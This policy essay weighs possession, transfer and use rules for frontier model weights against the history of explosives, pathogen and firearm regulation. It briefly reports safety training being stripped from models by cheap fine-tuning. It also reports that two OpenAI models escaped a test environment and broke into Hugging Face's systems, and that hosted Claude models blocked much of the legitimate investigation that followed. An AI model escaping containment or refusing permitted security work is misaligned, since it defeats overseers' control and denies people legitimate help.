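# Regulating frontier model weights by possession, transfer or use: lessons from dangerous goods law

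## What does it mean to regulate a thing by possession, transfer or use?

Governments control dangerous things by limiting who may hold them, who may pass them on, or what people may do with them. Laws on explosives, pathogens, firearms, industrial chemicals and radioactive material combine these approaches in different proportions, and each approach has had successes and failures. Governments now face the same choice for the files that contain frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

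### Model weights, open and closed

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot consists mainly of a long list of numbers, which developers call weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the calculation that combines them with a user's text produces useful answers. When training ends, the developer can save the numbers as a file. Anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training or seeing the data behind it. This saves them a lot of money, because the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

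The file is not large by the standards of modern storage. In *Open-weight AI models*, Copes gives the example of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that Meta released in August 2026. It normally needs more than 55 gigabytes of memory, or about two bytes per weight. Meta also offers versions that store each number less precisely and fit in under 20 gigabytes, small enough for a personal computer. Frontier models are much larger, but even a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

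Developers differ in whom they give the weights to. The weights of a closed-weight model stay on computers that belong to the developer or its chosen hosts, and users reach the model over a network. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access, from models that no outsider can use, through hosted apps and programming interfaces, to full download. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. The customer can use the adapted model but never receives its weights.

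"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach conditions. Meta's Llama models, for example, are free to download but come with a restrictive licence. For control, these differences matter less than whether the weights can be downloaded. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where weights become public, because the developer can then no longer monitor the model's use or revoke access.

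### Why holding the weights gives more power than using the model

A person who uses a hosted model sends a request and gets an answer, and the host can read the request and block it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a host can also limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. The holder can alter it and run it in private as often as the hardware allows.

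The ability to alter a model matters because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and more training can undo this. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Another team removed the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. The provider of a closed model can detect such an attempt and revoke the customer's access, but nobody can do this to a person working on a private copy.

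Hosted access can still help a person with bad intentions. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four US developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information that US export law would probably restrict, in at least one category of equipment. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result is a proof of concept. But it suggests that rules about weights, however good, would cover only part of the risk from these models.

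Lawful users benefit from holding weights too. They can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, and study how it works. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes a case from July 2026 in which two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. Hugging Face's staff first used hosted Claude models to investigate, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. A security team that holds its own weights does not depend on a host to decide which work is legitimate. Anthropic, which develops Claude and competes with open-weight developers, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but warns that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

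The question of how to regulate weights became urgent in mid-2026. The US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A month later, officials in Washington reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic could comply by switching both models off for every customer, but no company can switch off weights that people have already downloaded. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that this could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

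### The three designs

A possession rule governs who may hold a thing, whether or not they use it. In places that require a dog licence, the keeper needs one even if the dog never leaves the garden. A transfer rule governs selling, giving, shipping, exporting or publishing a thing. Under a ban on selling alcohol to children, the shopkeeper commits the offence by making the sale, even if the child never drinks the alcohol. A use rule governs what people may do with a thing, or makes them liable for the harm it does. Speed limits are use rules, so they restrict how fast people drive but don't stop them owning a fast car.

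Possession is different from ownership. Someone who borrows a car possesses it without owning it. The US Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Henderson v. United States* (Kagan, 2015). Tony Henderson, a Border Patrol agent, surrendered his guns to the FBI while facing a drug charge and then pleaded guilty to a felony. Federal law forbids felons to possess firearms, so Henderson asked the FBI to give the guns to a friend who had agreed to buy them. The FBI refused, arguing that the transfer would itself amount to possession by Henderson. The Court rejected this argument because the statute left his ownership intact, and the right to sell a thing is separate from the right to possess it. A court could therefore approve the transfer, provided that Henderson would have no control over the guns afterwards.

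The same opinion distinguishes actual possession, which is direct physical control, from constructive possession, which is the power and intent to control a thing that someone else physically holds. Constructive possession is the more useful idea for files. A company that stores weights on a rented server abroad never touches the disk, but it can run, copy or delete the file, so it has the kind of control that Kagan describes. A customer who only sends questions to a hosted model can do none of this, and so uses the model without possessing the weights.

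Ownership is a poor guide to who can do harm with a model. Someone who downloads Llama has a complete working copy, while Meta keeps its rights in the model and sets the licence terms. A law that bound only model owners would leave out almost everyone able to run one.

Possession rules also vary in strictness. A ban forbids holding the thing, either for everyone or for a class of people, such as those with felony convictions. A licensing rule lets people hold it only after an authority has examined and approved them. A register records who holds what. Without a register, the police may know that a quarry owner is licensed to keep explosives, but not how many should be in the store. A register without licensing can help trace a stolen item to its last lawful holder, but it need not keep unsuitable people from holding the item. Transfer and use can also require licences. For example, an exporter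 may need one to ship a product, and a driver needs one to take a car on the road.

Proposals for model weights have drawn on all three designs. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, mentions bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on hosted access. Distribution bans and export controls are transfer rules. A licence for receiving firms works as a possession rule if it still binds them after delivery. Limits on hosted access are use rules, because they leave the weights where they are and control what users can do with the model.

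### Where each rule acts

Each rule applies at different points in the life of a thing, and each requires an inspector to see something different.

| Stage | Rule that acts | What an inspector must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Possession, because the maker is the first holder | The factory or data centre, and how much comes out of it |
| Storage | Possession | The thing itself, and a record to check it against |
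| Handover | Transfer for the giver, possession for the receiver | Both parties and the exchange between them |
| Use | Use | The act, or the harm and a trail back to a person |
| Disposal | Possession, until the holder destroys the thing | Proof that nothing remains |

Transfer rules apply for the shortest time, since they cover only the handover. They work best when each side knows who the other is and at least one of them, such as a shop or an exporter, has a business to lose. Just Security describes US export controls as designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", which fits a company emailing drawings to a foreign factory much better than a public download. Transfer rules also don't cover people who make the thing themselves, and they do little about people who obtained it before the rules began.

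A possession rule applies from when a thing is made until it is disposed of. This gives inspectors many chances to find a breach, but only if they can lawfully enter the place where the thing is and recognise it. A use rule applies only when the holder uses the thing. That is tolerable for speeding, where most single offences do little harm and the police catch enough drivers to deter many others. It is much less tolerable where one act could kill many people, since punishment comes after the act, and only if investigators can trace it to someone.

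### Five properties that decide what works

Whether inspectors can see what they need to depends heavily on the thing being regulated, and five of its properties matter most: whether people can copy it, whether use destroys it, how easily others can detect it, how many people lawfully hold it, and whether the authorities can recover it after a loss. A stick of dynamite and a weights file are useful to compare on these properties.

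Someone with no knowledge of AI can copy a weights file perfectly, for little more than the cost of storage. Making another stick of dynamite requires more nitroglycerine and another run of a hazardous manufacturing process, so the supply depends on what factories produce. Theft of weights is also harder to detect. A stock count will reveal that dynamite is missing, but it won't reveal that someone has copied a weights file, because the original stays in place. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is some reassurance, but less than the same record would provide for dynamite.

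A stick of dynamite explodes only once and deteriorates in storage, so a stolen box allows a limited number of blasts within a limited time. Model weights do not wear out, and one copy can answer any number of requests for as long as its holder can supply chips and electricity. The model falls behind the frontier as developers release better ones, but it can still do everything it could do before.

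Dynamite is easier to detect than model weights, because it has bulk and gives off vapours that trained dogs can smell. An encrypted copy of the weights looks like any other encrypted data. Inspectors may find it easier to detect the weights being moved or used, since moving terabytes out of a company's network takes time and bandwidth, and running a very large model takes specialised hardware. Neither clue helps much with a model that fits on a personal computer.

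The number of lawful holders depends on whether the developer releases the model's weights. Dynamite goes mainly to businesses such as mines, quarries and demolition firms, which an authority can list and visit. The list for a closed-weight model may be even shorter, consisting of the developer and a few hosts, although many employees and machines inside those companies may have access. There is no such list for a popular open-weight model. Toh and Jain note that public repositories hold millions of models, a substantial share of which are altered versions of relatively few originals. A developer that publishes a model's weights can increase its holders from a handful of known ones to an unknown number of anonymous ones in a day.

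Dynamite and model weights differ most in recovery. When the police find a stolen box of dynamite, they can destroy it and end the danger from those sticks. Finding a stolen weights file achieves much less, because the police would also have to establish that the thief made no other copies. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined person can still get the model from someone who saved it earlier or posted it elsewhere.

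## Why did the law on explosives and pathogens move from transfer to possession?

Mines need explosives and vaccine laboratories need dangerous pathogens, so governments have rarely tried to ban either outright. Early laws governed how factories made these things, how merchants stored them, or how one holder shipped them to another. Britain in 1883 and the United States in 2001 and 2002 also regulated who could have them, each time soon after an attack or the discovery of a plot. Under the older rules, the authorities had known too little about who held the material and had too little power over suspicious holders.

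### Britain: from safe storage to suspicious possession

The British *Explosives Act 1875* dealt mainly with accidents. It allowed people to make gunpowder only in licensed factories, and to store it only in those factories, in licensed magazines (buildings for keeping explosives) or on registered premises. Applicants for a factory licence had to submit a scale plan showing the buildings, the protective mounds and the distances between them. Factories had to keep matches and loose iron out of the danger buildings, for instance by giving workers clothes without pockets.

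These storage rules already limited possession, but they regulated where gunpowder was kept more than who kept it. A private user could keep up to 30 pounds without a licence. Someone who kept more in an unauthorised place could lose the powder and be fined up to two shillings per pound of powder, or up to £10 for 100 pounds.

In April 1883, during a bombing campaign by Irish republicans, police in London arrested a man who had nearly 200 pounds of liquid in rubber bags. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, government experts believed it was nitroglycerine. Four days later the Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, told the Commons why the 1875 Act was inadequate. Hansard records him complaining that any private person could keep 15 pounds of dynamite, so ten people in a lodging house could have 150 pounds between them. People with registered premises could keep 60 pounds,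 and local authorities could not refuse to register anyone, however unfit. Harcourt pointed out that a man in custody in Birmingham for making nitroglycerine could, if released, demand the right to keep 60 pounds of dynamite.

Possessing explosives with intent to commit a felony was already a crime, but the maximum sentence was two years and prosecutors had to prove the intent. The Attorney General said that proving intent would often be very difficult, even when prosecutors were morally certain of it. Under section 4 of the *Explosive Substances Act 1883*, they only had to show circumstances that raised a reasonable suspicion that the holder had no lawful purpose. The holder then had to show a lawful purpose or face up to 14 years of penal servitude. Harcourt compared this to the law on burglars' tools, under which a man found at night with a picklock already had to explain himself.

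Both Houses passed the bill in a single day. In the Lords, the Marquess of Salisbury called it panic legislation and objected that it would be permanent. According to Hansard, he also complained that the definition of an explosive covered ingredients with innocent uses, such as sulphuric acid and sawdust. In the Commons, one member worried that the law could catch a suspected poacher with an ounce of gunpowder, since poaching is not a lawful purpose. Ministers replied that nobody would face trial without the Attorney General's consent. Salisbury was right that the law would last, as prosecutors used section 4 against Chez Copeland over explosives he had in April 2018, according to a UK Supreme Court judgment.

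Such an offence helps only after the police have found the explosives, so the government also began to screen people in advance, using its power to set conditions on the sale and possession of nitroglycerine explosives. By May 1883 anyone who wanted to keep dynamite needed a certificate from the police or the justices that they were a proper person to have it. Hansard records that when Harcourt was asked whether criminals had been buying from dealers, he answered that "we do not know how persons become possessed of that explosive". The certificates would give the government a register of holders. They were free, but the manufacturers protested, and one member said sales had halved in certain mining districts. Harcourt replied that hardly any complaints came from the people who used explosives.

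British law still screens the holders of explosives. Under *The Explosives Regulations 2014* (2014), the chief officer of police decides whether an applicant is a fit person to hold an explosives certificate. Police Scotland issues one certificate for acquiring explosives for immediate use, with none kept overnight, and another for acquiring explosives and keeping them in an approved store. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Explosives Regulations 2014* (2014), the regulations also control transfers, bar prohibited persons from handling most explosives, and require holders to keep records and report losses. Possession licensing has strengthened the transfer rules, because a seller can ask for a certificate and rely on the checks the police have already made on the buyer.

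### The United States: closing the in-state gap

American industry used more than 5 billion pounds of explosives a year in the early 2000s, and coal mines bought 68% of what manufacturers sold, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Implementation* (2005). Congress had set up the federal licensing system in Title XI of the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970. Manufacturers, importers and dealers needed a licence, but buyers needed a federal permit only if they transported, shipped or received explosives across state lines. ATF (2003), the agency that licenses explosives, explained in an industry newsletter that a person who bought dynamite from a dealer in their own state and used it there needed no federal permit.

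Congress closed this gap in November 2002 with the Safe Explosives Act, part of the Homeland Security Act. From May 2003 everyone who received explosives needed a federal licence or permit, even for a purchase within one state. The Act created a cheaper "limited permit" for occasional users, such as a farmer clearing tree stumps. ATF planned to charge $25 for this permit, which lasted a year and covered up to six purchases from sellers in the holder's own state.

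The Act also lengthened the list of prohibited persons, who may not receive or possess explosives even if their employer has a permit. The list already included felons, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, and people whom a court had judged mentally incompetent or committed to an institution. Congress added most foreign citizens without permanent residence, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and Americans who had renounced their citizenship. People on the list can apply to ATF for an exception.

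The American change was less complete than the British one. The permit requirement in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts* section still applies to transporting, shipping or receiving explosives. On that wording, a person who bought dynamite legally before May 2003 did not violate it by keeping the dynamite. Congress extended control over possession mainly through the list of prohibited persons, the storage rules and the inspections that come with a permit.

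### What a permit holder must do

A quarry company that wants to buy explosives regularly must apply to ATF for a permit and send fingerprints and photographs of the managers who direct its explosives work. It must also identify every employee who will possess explosives. Before 2003 the government checked owners and managers but not the blasters, warehouse workers and drivers who handled the material. ATF now counts anyone with physical or constructive possession as a possessor, including a supervisor who keeps the keys to a magazine but does not touch the explosives inside.

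An ATF investigator then visits the site to check the storage. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of ATF’s Explosives Inspection Program* (2013) describes five types of permitted magazine, with minimum distances from roads, railways and buildings that depend on the weight and type of explosive. Once the quarry has its permit, it must record the explosives it acquires and what happens to them. It must also write a daily summary of what went into each magazine, what came out and what remains. It keeps these records for five years. At least once every three years, an investigator returns to count the stock and compare it with the records.

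The count makes this system enforceable. If the books show 400 sticks of dynamite and the magazine contains 380, the quarry has to account for the difference. ATF's *Reporting theft or loss of explosive materials* requires it to telephone the agency within 24 hours of discovering a theft or loss, and to tell the local authorities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Failure to report theft or loss*, a permit holder that fails to report a theft can face up to five years in prison, and anyone else up to one year.

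### Pathogens: from recording shipments to registering holders

US law on pathogens shows the switch most clearly, because Congress tried a transfer rule first and replaced it within six years. An earlier law, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, dealt with why someone held a biological agent. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) explains that prosecutors had to prove that the holder did not have peaceful intentions. British prosecutors were in a similar position before 1883.

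In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, obtained plague bacteria by mail order from a commercial supplier. The most serious charge officials could bring against him was mail fraud, according to *The Select Agent Rule* (2002) from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the health department to regulate transfers of the most dangerous agents. The CDC listed 38 microbes and toxins as "select agents". To send or receive one, a laboratory had to register, report each transfer and deal only with other registered laboratories.

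Regulating transfers was a sensible answer to the Harris case, in which the danger lay in a sale to a stranger. But it left CDC without a list of who held the agents. A laboratory that kept anthrax in a freezer and never shipped any did not have to register, and even a registered laboratory did not have to report pathogens it never transferred. The rule also required no federal background checks on staff who worked with the cultures.

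Shipment records are especially incomplete for living things, because living things multiply. A laboratory can grow a large stock from one small sample, so regulators can't tell much about its current stock from a record of the sample's arrival. In this respect pathogens are more like files than dynamite, although growing them takes skill and equipment.

In October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to targets in the US. The attacks made 22 people ill and killed five, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. Investigators needed to know which laboratories held anthrax, but a register of laboratories that shipped it could list only some of them.

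Congress changed the law in two stages. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose did not reasonably justify, so prosecutors no longer had to prove a plan to hurt anyone. The Act also barred certain "restricted persons" from access to select agents. In June 2002 the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, usually called the Bioterrorism Act, required every facility that possessed a select agent to register, whether or not it intended to ship any. The government mailed forms to facilities across the country and gave them until September 10 to declare what they had. The new system covered possession, use and transfer, and extended to diseases of plants and animals. The FBI also began to check each person who would have access.

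Regulating possession lets the government observe much more. In 2021 the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, approved 229 transfers. A regulator with only a transfer rule would have learned of little beyond these. The programme also knew of 233 registered organisations and more than 8,000 people with current clearance, and it carried out 206 inspections.

The number of registered organisations fell from 521 at the end of 2003 to 234 at the end of 2022, which makes the holders easier to supervise. But the number of people with approved access rose over roughly the same period, from 7,636 to 8,516. In its 20 years to 2023, the programme recorded no confirmed theft from a registered organisation. However, a thief could take a trace of a culture and leave the original apparently untouched, so some thefts might never be discovered.

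### Where possession licensing fell short

A possession rule creates a lot of routine work, and the explosives programme soon fell behind. By August 2004 the FBI had identified 1,157 possible prohibited persons among the employees whose names ATF had sent it, but ATF had denied access to only 502 of them. The other 655 could still legally handle explosives, because ATF let people keep working while their cases were pending. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that one of them had more than 20 arrests and at least three felony convictions. This person had since begun a 33-month prison sentence for theft, but still had ATF's permission to possess explosives.

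Some people never entered the system. In a sample of 683 employees, the inspectors found no record of an FBI check for 59, and ATF had cleared 25 of those 59 anyway. Employers had 30 days to report each new worker who would handle explosives, yet fewer than 8% of about 9,500 licensees had reported any between May 2003 and January 2005. Of the 50 companies with the most employees handling explosives, 24 had reported no new ones. So many large employers are unlikely to have hired nobody in 20 months. Either they ignored the rule or ATF failed to process their reports, and in both cases a prohibited person could have handled explosives until the next inspection, up to three years later.

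ATF did better on inspections, carrying out at least 94% of the required visits between 2006 and 2011, according to a 2013 review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Other gaps remained. Permit holders could go on buying for 45 days after their permits expired if they had applied to renew, but sellers could not reliably tell who had applied. The rules also required companies that closed to give their records to ATF or a successor, but fewer than half did. ATF's usual sanctions had no effect on the rest, because they had already given up their licences.

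The law also exempts some explosives from the permit system. ATF's *General Questions and Answers* (2003) explains that a person without a permit can buy up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder if they intend it solely for sporting, recreational or cultural use in antique guns and similar devices. Black powder is the gunpowder covered by the 1875 Act. The exemption spares hobbyists from having to get a permit, but it depends on the buyer's intent, which a shopkeeper can't check. The 2002 Act also didn't cover fertiliser and other common ingredients of explosives.

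Government stores were another exception. Federal, state and local agencies do not need ATF licences. Most must follow the federal storage rules, but ATF inspected their magazines only when invited. In July 2004 thieves took several hundred pounds of explosives from a store belonging to state and local government. GAO, the audit office of Congress, investigated and recommended that ATF make clear to public bodies that they too must report every theft.

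### The authorised insider

These failures all involved people the system should have stopped, but the anthrax letters raised the harder problem of someone it had approved. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and had authorised access to the bacteria. He died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

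Part of that evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters contained a mixture of unusual variants, and the FBI matched them to a flask of anthrax that Ivins oversaw. A National Academies committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Similar variants might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not fully explored this possibility. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's case or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

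If the FBI was right, the 1996 rule could not have prevented the attacks, because the spores came from a laboratory that held anthrax lawfully and did not have to be shipped to the attacker. The laws of 2001 and 2002 would have required the laboratory to register and Ivins to undergo a background check. But such a check covers things like past convictions or commitment to a mental institution, so it cannot reliably identify someone with a clean record who later decides to do harm. Ivins kept working at Fort Detrick for years after the new rules took effect. In 2021 the programme refused access to only 22 people.

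The government has since added controls on people who already have access. In 2012 it created a category of "Tier 1" agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and set physical and information security standards for them. Laboratories that hold these agents must also assess each worker's suitability before granting access and continue to do so afterwards. The ongoing assessment depends heavily on colleagues noticing changes in someone they trust and being willing to report them.

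## Which firearm laws worked: checks on sale, licences for owners or registers?

Explosives and pathogens have few enough lawful holders for inspectors to visit them all. But roughly a third of American adults own a gun, and civilians hold an estimated 400 million guns, so no agency could count those in every home as ATF counts the dynamite at a quarry. Congress chose a strict register for a few kinds of weapon and lighter rules on the sale of the rest. States have added their own checks and licences at different times, so researchers can compare the designs.

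### How US law layers the designs

Congress began by regulating the weapons of Prohibition-era gangsters. The National Firearms Act of 1934 put a $200 tax on making or transferring machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and silencers. The tax was about the price of a new submachine gun. The Act also created a federal register of these weapons and their holders. The original bill also covered pistols and revolvers, but Congress removed them before passing it. Since January 2026 the tax has been zero for silencers and short-barrelled guns, which must still be registered, but it remains $200 for machine guns.

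The main federal law for ordinary guns is the Gun Control Act of 1968. Anyone in the business of selling guns needs a federal licence, and licensed dealers must record each buyer. The Act also lists prohibited persons, much like the list for explosives. For the first 25 years, buyers signed a form stating that they were not prohibited persons, and federal law did not require dealers to check.

In a 1986 Act, Congress tightened the law on machine guns and loosened it on most other guns. The Act closed the register to new civilian machine guns, so a private person can now own a machine gun only if it was lawfully in circulation by May of that year. It also forbade the federal government to set up a register of ordinary guns or their owners.

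The Brady Act of 1993 added a check. From February 1994, people buying handguns from dealers in states without an equivalent law had to wait up to five days while local officials checked their records. In late 1998 a computer system run by the FBI replaced the wait and extended the checks to rifles and shotguns. If the FBI has not decided within three business days, the dealer may usually complete the sale. In 2015 Dylann Roof bought a pistol this way and used it to kill nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI later said it should have stopped the purchase.

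### How a private sale escapes the check

Licensed dealers must run the Brady check, but someone who occasionally sells a gun from their own collection does not need a licence. Suppose a woman in Ohio buys a pistol from a shop. She shows identification, fills in the federal form and passes the check, and the shop keeps the form. Two years later she advertises the pistol online and sells it for cash to a man from the same state. Federal law does not require her to check his record, ask his name or write anything down. She commits a crime only if she knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that he is a prohibited person, so she has little reason to ask. If he is a felon, he breaks the law by taking the gun, but the sale involves no check that would reveal his record.

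Now suppose the police find the pistol at the scene of a robbery. ATF has no central list of buyers to search, so it gives the serial number to the manufacturer, follows the sales records to the shop, and gets the woman's name from the form. She says she sold the gun to a stranger, and ATF can't trace it any further.

A felon can also send a friend with a clean record to buy a gun from a dealer. The friend commits a crime by lying about who the gun is for, but passes the check. Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026) write in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* that these "straw" purchases are the second most common source of crime guns. They also cite survey estimates that 28% to 43% of guns come from sources other than licensed dealers. Dealer checks also miss home-made guns, including those printed from computer files or assembled from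 part-finished kits that the law does not count as guns.

### What changed after the Brady Act

The Brady Act changed the rules in some states and not others, so researchers could compare the two groups. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared 32 states that had to introduce checks with 18 states and the District of Columbia, which already had similar laws. The study used death records from 1985 to 1997 and adjusted for age, poverty, alcohol consumption and other factors. It concentrated on adult victims because gun homicides of young people had begun to diverge between the two groups before the Act took effect.

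Adult homicide rates changed similarly in both groups. In the states with new checks, the gun homicide rate fell by an extra 0.12 per 100,000 adults, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 1.12 to a rise of 0.88. The clearest change was in the gun suicide rate among people aged 55 and over, which fell by 0.92 per 100,000, or about 6%. Only the states that had also introduced a waiting period showed a clear fall, so the delay probably mattered more than the check. Even there, some people may have turned to other methods, and the fall in total suicides was not statistically significant.

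This result is weaker evidence against checks than it looks. Traffickers carry guns across state lines, so if the new checks reduced the supply reaching New York from Georgia, killings could have fallen in both states and the comparison would not have shown it. Dealers also recorded the names of handgun buyers before 1994, which may already have deterred many felons from buying from them. Refusing sales may also prevent too few deaths to show up in state death rates. Ludwig and Cook applied the findings of an earlier Californian study to the 44,000 people refused handguns in the affected states in 1996, and predicted only eight fewer homicides.

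They thought the unregulated market outside the shops was a more important limit. It accounted for about 40% of gun transfers and supplied juveniles and criminals with most of their guns.

### Extending the check to private sales

Several states have tried to close this gap with "universal" checks, which cover private sales. The seller and buyer usually have to go to a licensed dealer, who checks the buyer as if the dealer were selling the gun. California adopted this rule in 1991 and at the same time barred people convicted of certain violent misdemeanours from having guns.

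*California's comprehensive background check and misdemeanor violence prohibition policies and firearm mortality* (Castillo-Carniglia et al., 2019) used synthetic control, which compares California with a weighted average of other states chosen to match its death rates before the change. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect of the law. Drawing on 32 states, the study found no net change in gun homicide over ten years. Gun suicides fell, but suicides by other means fell by a similar amount.

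Poor records might explain this, because many convictions in the 1990s never reached the databases used for dealers' checks. But Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states*, studied laws that took effect between 2013 and 2015, when records were much better. They found no clear effect on gun homicide in Colorado, Oregon or Washington, and could not build a good comparison for Delaware.

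Charbonneau and colleagues then studied gun robberies and assaults, which are more common than killings, in the same four states and Vermont. Again they could not distinguish any effect from chance, but their estimate for robbery was imprecise. It ranged from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more robberies per 100,000 people, when the average rate was roughly 30, so the data fit anything from a fall of nearly a third to a rise of more than a quarter.

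A simple explanation for these results is that many private sellers ignore the law. In a 2019 national survey cited by Charbonneau and colleagues, 22% of gun owners in states with universal checks had obtained their latest gun without one. A news release about the Californian study puts the figure for California at 15% to 20%. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues noted in 2019 that recent universal check laws had not reliably increased the number of checks. Sellers who skip the check run little risk, because police who find a rifle in someone's house usually cannot tell when the owner bought it or from whom. An illegal private sale therefore looks the same as a legal one made before the law took effect.

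### Licensing the buyer

Other states check the buyer before the sale. Under a permit-to-purchase law, a person must get a permit from the police or another public agency before buying a gun, even from a private seller. Connecticut adopted such a law for handguns in 1995. Missouri had one for most of the twentieth century and repealed it in 2007.

*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of studies that use this method, describes an early study that attributed a 40% fall in gun homicide between 1995 and 2005 to Connecticut's law. A simpler comparison with other states gave a smaller fall. *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, published by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues in 2020, used data up to 2017 and estimated the fall at 27.8%. It also estimated that gun homicide in Missouri was 47.3% higher after the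 repeal than it would otherwise have been, and found no consistent effect from universal checks without permits in Maryland and Pennsylvania.

The Missouri figure probably overstates the effect of the repeal. Homicides without guns also rose, by 18.1%, which the repeal of a gun permit can hardly explain. If whatever caused that rise increased gun homicides by the same proportion, the repeal would account for a rise of about 25%, which is still large. The law that repealed the permit also widened the right to use force against intruders, so this smaller rise may not be due to the repeal alone.

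Later work supports the link but doesn't settle the size of the effect. In *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths*, Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found that among people aged 15 to 24, gun deaths fell after Connecticut adopted its law and gun suicides rose after Missouri repealed its own. Results were mixed for Maryland, which adopted a permit law later, and Michigan, which repealed one.

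### Does a licence work better than a check?

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) provides the most direct comparison, using one statistical model for 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Laws requiring a permit for every gun were associated with an 18.3% lower rate of gun homicide, while universal background checks alone were associated with no significant change. Permits had no clear link to homicides without guns, so a general fall in violence is less likely to explain the result.

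But only seven states in the study had permit laws covering all guns, and the margin of error for permits ran from a 32% reduction to a 1.9% reduction. For universal checks it ran from a 5.3% reduction to a 13.6% increase, so the two ranges slightly overlap. States with permit laws also had lower gun homicide rates before they passed them. Siegel's method helps account for this difference by comparing each state with its own past, but it cannot rule out that the rates were already falling for other reasons.

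In January, the research organisation RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of American gun policy research, which covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. RAND is now more confident that permits may reduce homicide. Yet it still rates the evidence for permits below the evidence for checks, according to Napoletano (2026) in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. The review finds "moderate" evidence that dealer checks reduce gun homicides and that extending them to private sales reduces total homicides, but only "limited" evidence for permits.

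These grades measure how much evidence supports a finding, not how large a law's effect is. In an earlier edition, "moderate" meant that at least two studies supported a conclusion and none contradicted it, according to The Trace (2020), a news site about guns. A law with a small effect can therefore get a higher grade than one with a large effect that few researchers have studied. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* warns that studies often lack the statistical power to detect a law's effects because there are only 50 states to compare.

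There are still good reasons to expect permits to work better. Siegel notes that applicants generally have to deal with the police in person, and that permit checks search state records that a federal check can miss, such as restraining orders and violent misdemeanours. Like the British explosives certificate, a permit also makes checking easier for private sellers, who can ask to see it instead of taking a stranger to a gun shop. The evidence favours permits over universal checks alone, but it comes mainly from a few states whose laws made several changes at once. For example, Connecticut's also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun and required a safety course. Missouri's repeal removed the check on private handgun sales along with the permit, so its effects don't show how much better a permit is than a check alone.

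We could learn little about licensing possession from even a strong result for permits, because most permit-to-purchase laws apply when someone acquires a gun and do not affect the guns they already own. Better evidence on possession comes from laws that bar people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns. Napoletano reports that RAND found moderate evidence that these laws reduce killings of intimate partners, and that the evidence is stronger where the law also makes people hand in their guns.

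### Why gun registers fail

A register would make all of these laws easier to enforce, because the police could ask a gun's last recorded holder what became of it. But someone has to record the guns people already own, and only the owners know about most of them.

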